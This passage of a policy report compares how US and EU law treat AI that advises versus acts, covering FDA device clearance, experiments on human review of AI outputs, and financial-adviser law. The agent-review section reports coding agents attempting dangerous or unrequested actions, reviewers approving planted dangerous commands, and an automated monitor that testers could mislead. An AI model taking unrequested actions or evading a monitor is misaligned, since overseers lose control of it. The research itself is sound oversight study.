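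Some clinical evidence comes from an earlier system. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) traces UpDoc to a Stanford trial, completed in 2022, in which a voice assistant managed long-acting (basal) insulin. Patients with the assistant reached a suitable dose in a median of 15 days, while most patients with standard care had not reached one after eight weeks. The trial had only 32 participants and its assistant predated today's language models, so it is better evidence for automated dose adjustment than for UpDoc's conversations.

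### Where the language model fits

FDA's public documents on the clearance describe a conversational "UpDoc Agent" but never mention a language model. In June 2026, however, UpDoc (2026) announced clearance of what it called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, connects that announcement to the December clearance. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, was less sure that the announcement and the clearance concerned the same version of the product.

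A government spokesperson later told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. Both statements could be true if FDA counts only devices in which a generative model performs the medical function itself. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, UpDoc's model handles the conversation, while a locked algorithm sets the dose.

This division greatly reduces what the model can get wrong, because it can't invent a dose, but it can still pass on the wrong facts. A patient might say, "It was 210 after dinner, but 120 this morning." If the model records 210 as the morning reading, the fixed rule will raise a dose that should have stayed the same. Innolitics identifies this step as the main risk, and FDA's public summaries give no error rate for it.

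FDA also agreed in advance that UpDoc can make several kinds of change without a new submission. The company may add languages, support carbohydrate counting or update the maximum dose that clinicians can set. FDA requires all these changes to keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose. Letting a language model choose doses would fall outside this agreement.

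IDx-DR needed a trial with 900 people to recommend a specialist visit, while UpDoc needed none to change insulin doses, though a wrong dose can kill. UpDoc needed no trial because it could cite an older product and its dosing rules are simple enough to verify by testing the software. Testing the software can't verify an image classifier like IDx-DR, because the open question is how accurate it is on real patients. Neither how independently the software acts nor how severe a mistake would be explains the difference.

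### FDA's grid

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI offers a more general way to think about these differences. The paper has no legal force. The web page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to adopt the ideas.

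FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices places each software function on a grid according to its level of activity and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The four levels of activity are non-directive information, action-directing information, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the fullest account of FDA's examples.

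A score for the risk of cardiovascular disease is non-directive, while urging someone to seek emergency care is action-directing. Within the information levels, suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low on consequence. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, as does advice on adjusting basal insulin, which is roughly what UpDoc gives.

At the autonomous end, FDA contrasts software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat with software that starts orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke. Both act alone, but FDA treats the stroke software as riskier. If a bleed rather than a clot caused the stroke, these drugs can kill the patient. The strep case is also easier because a test has already confirmed the diagnosis, so the software only has to choose a standard treatment. Stroke is harder to regulate because brain tissue dies while the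 patient waits, so requiring a doctor's approval can also harm the patient.

The boundary between informing and directing is gradual. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive by being more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A chatbot can start with general information and move to instructions over several turns, and FDA is considering how to judge such conversations as a whole.

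*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes to the standard method of assessing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this reading, more autonomy means less oversight, so an error is more likely to cause harm. That holds only if the overseers catch errors. This reading also leaves out how often errors occur, and the Control-IQ trial shows that an autonomous system can do better than the people it replaces.

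The grid has no separate axis for how tightly the action is bounded. A controller that can give at most a small correction each hour and one that can empty the pump's reservoir both count as fully autonomous. FDA could account for the difference on the consequence axis, since a cap limits the worst possible output. Asking about bounds directly would be clearer, because developers can often tighten them more easily than they can make the software more accurate.

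### Testing software that plans its own steps

To assess devices before sale, FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo benchmark tests and then clinical confirmation, which could range from a review of past cases to a prospective trial. One option is shadow deployment, in which the software runs in a working clinic but staff don't see its outputs.

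One of the ten proposed benchmark elements concerns agents. According to Innolitics, it covers whether an agent plans within safe limits, recognises when a tool has returned an error, and stops at human checkpoints before irreversible actions. Requiring checkpoints seems right for an agent that works through a patient's records and then orders a procedure, but it would be too strict as a universal rule. An insulin dose is also irreversible, yet a closed-loop system's caps and constant measurement already provide much of the protection a checkpoint would.

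Many healthcare agents would never face these tests. Hall Render notes that care coordination, documentation and patient outreach may fall outside FDA's authority, while an agent that controls another device or takes clinically significant action may fall within it. Covington points out that FDA proposes no separate framework for agents. FDA also does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I to III.

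### What the comments dispute

FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. One dispute is over what the grid should be for. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports using the two axes to guide risk management and evidence but opposes letting them become a new classification system in practice (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). It also worries that small differences in how a developer describes a product could lead to very different burdens, so that companies design around the boundaries instead of the risks.

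That worry is reasonable, but it applies to any system with categories, including the current one. The Chamber's request for objective criteria is harder to answer. FDA has said that a disclaimer doesn't make an output non-directive, but it hasn't explained what does, so two reviewers could easily place the same chatbot at different levels.

FDA is considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, since patients may be less able to judge an output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA links this idea to the independent review criterion for decision support. The Chamber objects to presuming higher risk just because the user is a patient. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication.

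The Chamber and FDA disagree less than they appear to. The Chamber's tool is safer because a clinician will see the information before anyone acts on it, and FDA is worried about cases where no clinician does. FDA would address most of both concerns if it presumed higher risk but let developers rebut that presumption by showing that a qualified person reviews the output.

Commenters also disagree about the comparison with medical training. The Chamber would rather test specific tasks than certify a general "competency", a term that could suggest software has a doctor's broader judgement. FDA's approach would already tie the tests to a product's intended use, so this dispute may be largely about wording. Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are mostly existing kinds of device testing under new names. Her more basic criticism is that FDA doesn't discuss how developers should specify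 acceptable performance for software whose outputs vary.

Another of FDA's ideas is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Someone would then have to bear the cost of the errors that monitoring finds. The provider groups' demand that developers take responsibility, which Vaidya reported, bears on who that should be.

### European classes and the AMA's labels

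The EU's Medical Device Regulation has separate rules for software that informs decisions and for closed-loop devices, which act on their own readings. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in Class IIa by default. It moves to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to Class III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Unlike US law, Rule 11 has no exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can check.

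In Europe, Rule 22 puts treatment devices in Class III, the highest class, if they have a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. Its examples include closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators. This comes closest to basing regulatory requirements on autonomy, though it applies only to treatment devices, whose errors tend to be serious anyway. An automated insulin system is therefore in Class III in Europe, while its controller is in the middle class in the US.

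In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the device regulations, including a revision of Rule 11 that would allow more software into the lower risk classes. The changes will take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council approve them.

The American Medical Association (AMA) sorts AI for a different purpose. It publishes the codes that US doctors use for billing, and an appendix to them divides AI by the work it does for the physician:

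- *Assistive* software detects relevant data without drawing conclusions, such as by marking a spot on a scan.
- *Augmentative* software analyses or measures the data, and a physician still interprets the result.
- *Autonomous* software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a physician's involvement at the time.

The autonomous class has three levels. At level I, the software offers a diagnosis or treatment options, and a physician must act on them. At level II, it initiates the action but alerts the physician, who can override it. At level III, it initiates the action, and the physician must step in to contest it. The prescription that goes to the pharmacy after an hour unless a doctor cancels it would probably be level II.

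The AMA's term "autonomous" therefore covers more than software that executes. Level I software reaches its own conclusion but leaves the action to someone else, so it can still be advising. The eye test IDx-DR is autonomous under the AMA's scheme because no physician interprets the image, but on FDA's activity axis its referral looks more like action-directing information. A law that used the word "autonomous" without specifying which meaning applies could put IDx-DR and an insulin pump under the same rules.

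## What experiments show about human review

A reviewer improves an AI's output only if they correct more errors than they introduce. The exemption for decision support rests on the assumption that clinicians can do this if they have enough information and time. Relying on an approval button means assuming that whoever clicks it can do the same. In experiments, reviewers have caught between about one in twenty errors and more than nine in ten, depending on the conditions.

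### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In an early experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. People may check even less carefully when errors are rare, so the experiment doesn't necessarily exaggerate the problem, even though a clinic would hardly keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

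Experiments with language models have since produced similar results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the model. Doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. These scores average all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. Every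 doctor had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

Review looks better in a study where doctors had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. The physicians could then revise their answers after seeing the answer and sources from CORA, a language model system that searches medical literature. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They did not defer to CORA blindly; when a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65% of the time.

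*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports some reassuring evidence from a trial in real consultations. The researchers tried to train a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. It did little better than chance, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments. This is weaker evidence than a trial with planted errors would provide, because nobody tested how the doctors would respond to a bad assessment.

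### What people approve when an agent asks

Most of the evidence on agents comes from software development, where they were first used heavily. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or modified a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

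Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex. The figure alone doesn't establish this, because nearly all the requests may have been harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves about 99% of the requests it assesses to act outside a restricted environment. A perfect reviewer might well approve almost everything too. To learn whether people are checking, someone has to plant a request that they ought to refuse.

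In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers reviewed permission requests during coding sessions. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with its own automated check. The testers also had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and developers protecting their own code may do better. The lower refusal rate later in sessions is consistent with people getting tired of the prompts.

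Laypeople did better in a shorter experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones. They also distinguished among the unrequested actions, with 30 of 34 participants allowing a call to the airport to confirm a flight but only 7 allowing a public post announcing that the user was travelling. They had three advantages over a developer who sees a hundred technical commands in an afternoon: the descriptions were in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal.

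As people gain experience with an AI agent, they more often let it work without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving everything to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction, so the higher rate doesn't show that they are stopping dangerous actions. Interrupting also can't call back an email that the agent has already sent, although Claude classified only 0.8% of agents' actions in Anthropic's data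 as irreversible.

Some approvals may just reflect fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. People seem to engage more with an agent's plan than with its individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but 3% of permission requests, though they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is unsafe.

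Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, which was not significantly different from the 67% among other developers. Reviewing the code is not enough because some actions, such as reading a file of passwords, leave no trace in it. For most kinds of action, developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than others did.

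### What helps reviewers and what hinders them

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied errors that nothing flags by having 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the checks that participants could run but violated a requirement in the task description. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes where they failed. This suggests that quick reviews deserve suspicion, but it doesn't show that five more minutes would have been enough to fix the rest, since fixing a defect after finding it also takes time. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded, as they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures.

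Knowledge of the subject helps reviewers catch errors. Beginners at Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with nine readers, false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without the AI. Expertise does not fully protect reviewers, however. The experienced radiologists in the mammogram study misjudged more than half of the cases that came with wrong suggestions.

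The effect of volume is hard to separate from the effect of errors being rare, because a reviewer who sees many outputs usually sees long runs of good ones. Dissanayake and colleagues found, in a small number of cases, that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. If that holds up, a visible failure makes reviewers more vigilant only briefly. None of these experiments varied the error rate while holding everything else constant, and in the planted-error trials with doctors, a third to a half of the advice was wrong. The share of agents' requests that are dangerous is probably much smaller. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous and the reviewer catches 5% of the dangerous ones, as the tired testers did. The agent would then interrupt the reviewer 2,000 times, on average, for each dangerous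 action the reviewer stops.

The order in which a reviewer sees the evidence and the AI's answer may also matter, but this is less well supported. The dermatology study required physicians to answer first and had no comparison group that saw CORA's answer at the start. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises a 2026 trial in which Everett and colleagues tested both orders. Doctors diagnosed better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, so seeing the AI's answer first doesn't necessarily ruin review.

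In the dermatology study, physicians who had been right when CORA was wrong kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign citations at random, and misleading citations may simply be more common on hard questions. Even so, the result complicates FDA's preference for software that shows its sources, because a source can help a doctor check a recommendation but can also make a wrong one more persuasive if the doctor misreads the source.

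### Attempts to make review work better

General training and warnings seem to do little to improve review. The doctors in the trial in Pakistan had just spent 20 hours learning about AI and its errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it didn't remove the problem. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines a change adds or removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands and requests for sensitive files without close review, perhaps because a diff gives them something specific to check.

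Specific warnings have worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors, all with AI training, assessed six cases, again with errors planted in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, coloured according to ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The traffic light is in effect a second automated review that shows the human where to look.

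The format of an explanation can matter as much as whether there is one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised 101 US radiologists to different kinds of advice on 20 cases. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses did not reliably improve accuracy. Radiologists who saw the list adopted its first diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong, while those who saw step-by-step reasoning adopted a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time.

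This is evidence against the FDA's 2022 view that a list of options protects against automation bias better than a single answer. But the step-by-step version of the model was also right more often (80% of cases, against 65% for the top item on the list), so part of the benefit came from better advice. Explanations don't always help either. According to *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues found that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from systematically biased recommendations.

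In Yan's experiment, participants who wrote rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those asked to approve each action. For each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something, the rule-writers could allow it, forbid it, or have the agent ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. It is unclear why they approved so many, but perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

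Showing people their mistakes may be more promising. Halfway through the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw how their earlier solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of hidden defects before this feedback and 51% after it. Everyone received the feedback, though, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

### Would the AI do better without an override?

If reviewers miss most errors and sometimes reject good outputs, removing them could improve results. The evidence for this is fairly strong on some tasks. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors up to six written cases each. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources alone. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors using only conventional resources.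 In a later trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved when working with AI but did not outperform the AI alone.

The dermatology study shows how an override can lower accuracy even when the AI helps the doctor. The counts that Chanda and colleagues published imply the following results for the 736 decisions:

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
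| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

Seeing CORA's answers helped physicians, but they were still right less often than CORA alone (82.6% versus 87.5% of the time). Their review made its answers less accurate overall, because they corrected 31 of its 92 errors but got 67 questions wrong that it had answered correctly.

Human review added almost nothing to the automated check in Anthropic's experiment either. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and human testers caught only 6 that it missed. Blocking every command that either one rejected would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Among real-use sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is much weaker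 evidence than the experiment because it covers only flagged sessions and users chose their own settings.

Defenders of human review can reply that average accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 prescriptions, one of them a fatal overdose. A pharmacist who reviews the prescriptions stops the overdose but also changes some good prescriptions, which raises the total to 40 errors. The AI alone is more accurate on average, but most patients would choose to have the pharmacist's review. Trials with a few hundred exam-style questions are too small to measure errors this rare, and they don't measure harm to patients.

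This reply is reasonable but incomplete. It needs evidence that reviewers catch severe errors in particular, and Anthropic's testers mostly approved clearly dangerous commands. The best evidence for it comes from a different Anthropic dataset of 52 dangerous actions that Claude attempted in real sessions. The set includes actions that employees refused at the time, so attentive people working on their own projects do stop some of them. An earlier version of the automated check missed 17% of the 52, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers could mislead OpenAI's automated reviewer, and they don't expect it to protect against a model that hides its intentions.

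Even if an AI is more accurate, someone still has to explain a harmful decision and answer for it. That person doesn't have to be the reviewer, who may have had little control over the result.

### What a law can assume about a reviewer

When a person approves an output, a law can safely assume only that the person had an opportunity to object. Review can still work, since the dermatologists and Yan's participants did catch some errors. Lawmakers have better grounds to rely on a review when the reviewer knows the subject, handles a modest number of outputs and can see specific evidence for each one. Even then, the experiments don't support assuming that reviewers will catch any particular share of errors.

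The records a deployer would most likely offer as proof of careful review are weak evidence. Careful and careless reviewers can both approve 97% of proposals, reviewers feel confident even when they have missed errors, and a certificate in AI literacy does little to predict what its holder will catch. Planting errors and counting how many the reviewer stops is more informative. The lender whose reviewer handles 300 proposals a day could mix 20 bad ones into a week's 1,500, with a safeguard so that none takes effect. If the reviewer stopped only two, the approval step would be barely distinguishable from letting the agent act alone.

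## How financial law separates advisers from discretionary managers

Financial law gives a lot of weight to the client's opportunity to object. An adviser leaves each trading decision to the client, while a discretionary manager decides within a *mandate*, the written terms the client agreed to beforehand. Moving from advice to discretionary management adds duties and makes them last longer. Unlike US device law, though, financial law still regulates advice even when the recipient can check it.

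### One fiduciary duty for advice and management

The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people who advise others about securities as a business and for pay. An "adviser" under the Act may draw up a single financial plan or run a client's whole portfolio, and owes the client a fiduciary duty in both cases. The Act doesn't define that duty, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the Act, explained its view of the duty in *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019).

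The duty of loyalty requires advisers to eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully. The duty of care includes learning about the client's finances and goals, investigating an investment before recommending it, and giving advice in the client's best interest. A client's informed consent to a conflict doesn't excuse bad advice. Advisers who choose which broker carries out a trade must also seek the best overall result for the client, a duty known as best execution. This duty applies mostly to discretionary accounts, because advisers usually choose the broker for those accounts.

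How much the duty requires depends on what the adviser has agreed to do. An adviser who sells a one-time plan for a one-time fee probably has no duty to keep monitoring the client's investments, while one who charges a yearly percentage of the client's assets has a fairly extensive duty to do so. The two sides can agree on a schedule, such as quarterly reviews, if the adviser explains it fully and the client gives informed consent. They can't waive the fiduciary duty altogether, even if the client is sophisticated.

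The duty to monitor therefore doesn't depend on discretion. Suppose an adviser charges 1% a year to supervise the $100,000 portfolio from the earlier example but needs the client's approval for every trade. Shares drift from 60% to 68% of the portfolio, and the adviser doesn't notice for a year. The adviser may have breached the duty of care without deciding anything for the client. The client's right to reject recommendations offered no protection because the adviser never made one.

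### When a broker becomes an adviser

Brokers carry out trades for customers, traditionally for a commission, and many also recommend trades. The Advisers Act excludes them if their advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business and they receive no special compensation for it. In a second interpretation (Federal Register, 2019), the SEC explained that advice is incidental if it is connected with and reasonably related to the broker's primary business of carrying out trades. The amount and importance of the advice don't determine whether it is incidental, so a broker could recommend every investment a customer owns and still be excluded from the Act.

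The SEC treats a broker with unlimited discretion, who can buy and sell without consulting the customer, as an adviser. It reasons that such a broker continually makes investment decisions for the customer, which is more than giving advice in connection with trades.

The SEC makes room for discretion that is temporary or limited. Standing alone, none of these powers would normally turn a broker into an adviser:

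- choosing the price or time for an order when the customer has specified the security and the amount
- trading on isolated occasions while the customer is unavailable
- managing cash, such as by moving it between money market funds
- trading to meet obligations that the customer has specified, such as a lender's demand for more collateral
- selling a security to realise a tax loss and buying a similar one
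- buying a bond with a specified credit rating and maturity
- trading a security or type of security within specific parameters that the customer has set

The last power could cover a lot. "Keep 60% in this share fund and 40% in this bond fund" is a specific parameter, but a broker who follows it for ten years has continuing authority over the account. The SEC is concerned about discretion that is both comprehensive and continuous, and this authority is continuous but narrow. The SEC would look at the facts and circumstances, so the broker can't be sure in advance how it would treat the arrangement. An AI agent with a standing instruction to rebalance would raise the same question.

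Commenters disagreed about how much discretion to allow brokers. Several wanted any investment discretion to bring a broker under the Advisers Act. The bank UBS replied that discretion over time and price doesn't carry the risks that worry the SEC. That seems right, because the customer has already chosen the investment and the amount. The SEC also recognised that a broker who has to contact the customer before proceeding may get a worse price because of the delay.

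The SEC draws a similar distinction for monitoring. A broker may agree to review an account every quarter and recommend changes, but agreeing to monitor it continuously goes beyond incidental advice. Software can watch an account all day at little extra cost, so brokers may cross this limit more easily now than when the SEC set it in 2019.

### Written authority and supervision

Brokers must also follow the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Under FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, a broker may not use discretion until the customer has authorised one or more named individuals in writing and the firm has accepted the account in writing. The firm must then promptly approve each discretionary order in writing. It must also frequently review all discretionary accounts for trades that are too large or too frequent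 for the customer's resources and the character of the account.

Under this rule, a supervisor at the firm approves individual trades instead of the customer. The approval may come after the order has gone to the market, so it can't be relied on to prevent a bad trade. The experiments on human review also give little reason to expect careful checking from a supervisor who signs off hundreds of orders a day. The frequent account reviews are probably more useful, because excessive trading shows up in totals such as commissions and turnover even when each order looks harmless.

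FINRA exempts discretion over the time and price of a trade from all these requirements, but only if the customer has specified the security and the amount. This authority expires at the end of the business day on which the customer grants it, unless the customer extends it in a signed and dated written instruction. The broker must note any use of it on the order ticket. Orders for institutional accounts can be open-ended.

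This exception is much narrower than the SEC's list. A customer who asks for "a ten-year bond rated AA" has left the choice of bond to the broker. That doesn't make the broker an adviser, but Rule 3260 requires written authority and supervision. US law therefore regulates discretion in steps, and treats the broker as a full adviser only when the discretion is broad.

Rule 3260 has another exception, for acting on a customer's silence. In cases such as a merger of money market funds, a firm may mail customers a letter comparing the old and new funds, wait at least 30 days, and make the exchange if they haven't objected. The need for an exception suggests that acting on silence would otherwise count as discretion. By the same reasoning, software that sends a prescription after an hour unless a doctor cancels it is executing, not advising.

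FINRA's October 2026 policy agenda includes guidance on AI tools but doesn't list any change to Rule 3260.

### Two services in EU law

The EU's main law on investment services, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), treats advice and management as separate services. The consolidated text (EUR-Lex, 2025) defines investment advice as giving a client personal recommendations about one or more transactions in financial instruments, and portfolio management as managing portfolios under mandates from clients "on a discretionary client-by-client basis".

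Better Regulation's *Article 9 Investment advice* (2018), a copy of one of the detailed rules under MiFID II, says a recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for a particular person or bases it on that person's circumstances, and if it recommends a particular step, such as buying or selling a certain share. A supervisory briefing published by CONSOB, Italy's securities regulator, mentions firms that add disclaimers or ignore what they know about a client so that their recommendations won't count as advice. The FDA faces a similar problem with disclaimers on medical chatbots.

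Advisers and portfolio managers both have to assess suitability by asking about the client's knowledge and experience, ability to bear losses, investment objectives and risk tolerance. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2020) sets out the detailed rules. An adviser gives a retail client a written explanation of why a recommendation is suitable, normally before the trade. A portfolio manager has to apply the suitability test to its own decisions and send the client periodic reports, usually every three months, on the portfolio's holdings, performance and costs. For retail clients, the reports also explain how the investments fit the client's objectives.

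Because clients could otherwise wait up to three months to learn of a serious loss, managers must also notify them when a portfolio falls by 10%. Better Regulation's *Article 62 Additional reporting obligations for portfolio management or contingent liability transactions* (2018) gives the rule. If a portfolio was worth $100,000 at the start of the reporting period, the manager must tell the client by the end of the business day on which its value falls below $90,000. Another notice is due at $80,000 and at each further $10,000 fall. According to ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, the manager must value the portfolio at least once a day but doesn't have to do so continuously.

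The notice gives the client an early chance to change or end the mandate, though it doesn't prevent the loss. It may also lead clients to sell at a bad moment. The EU's Retail Investment Strategy, a package of changes to investor protection law, removes the notice for that reason, according to the Luxembourg bankers' association ABBL. The law firm Linklaters reported in June that the Council had endorsed the final package (*EU Retail Investment Strategy*, 2026). The law firm Matheson expected formal adoption in September 2026, followed by a transitional period before the main changes become binding (*The Retail Investment Strategy*). Stonehage Fleming's *Client Reporting Update* (2025) notes that the UK has already removed the requirement for retail clients.

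The risk of panic selling seems a better reason to change the message than to remove it, because a client who no longer approves each trade has few other ways to find out quickly that something has gone wrong.

### Leib and de facto control

A broker can control an account in practice even when the contract leaves every decision to the customer. Lawyers call this *de facto control*, and it comes up mostly in claims of *churning*, or trading excessively in a customer's account to earn commissions. The customer has to show that the broker controlled the account, and an SEC opinion describes that control as "either explicit or de facto".

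*Leib v. Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith* (1978), a federal district court decision in Michigan, sets out the duties on each side. Sheldon Leib, an accountant, deposited a $30,000 inheritance with Merrill Lynch in December 1971 and began trading actively, partly with borrowed money. Over 16 months he bought $298,507 of securities, almost ten times his deposit. He paid $8,318 in commissions and $1,807 in interest, so his investments had to gain about a third of the deposit to cover these costs. By the time he closed the account, almost nothing was left. He sued the firm and his broker, John Kulhavi, for churning and for failing to warn him that his trading pattern was unprofitable.

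The court held that a broker's duties in a non-discretionary account apply to one transaction at a time. The broker must study a stock before recommending it, explain its risks, disclose any personal interest, avoid misrepresenting important facts, get the customer's authorisation, and carry out the order promptly. These duties end when the transaction closes. The broker doesn't have to follow later news about the stock or object to a foolish pattern of trading.

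A broker with discretion over an account has continuing duties to manage it according to the customer's needs and objectives, follow the markets and respond to changes, report each completed trade, and explain the effects and risks of the overall course of trading. The same duties apply if the broker has taken control of an account that is non-discretionary on paper.

Courts weigh four kinds of facts to decide whether a broker has taken control of a customer's account. Customers are more likely to have lost control if they are very young, old or financially naive, or if they have a close personal or social relationship with the broker. Trades without prior approval are strong evidence of the broker's control. Frequent discussions about the account usually suggest that the customer kept control.

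All four factors favoured Merrill Lynch. Leib had training in accounting and finance, his relationship with Kulhavi was strictly professional, he approved every trade, and the two men usually spoke four or five times a day. The District Court ruled against Leib on both claims. Kulhavi had recommended virtually all the stocks Leib bought, but the court held that this did not prove control, because Leib made each final decision.

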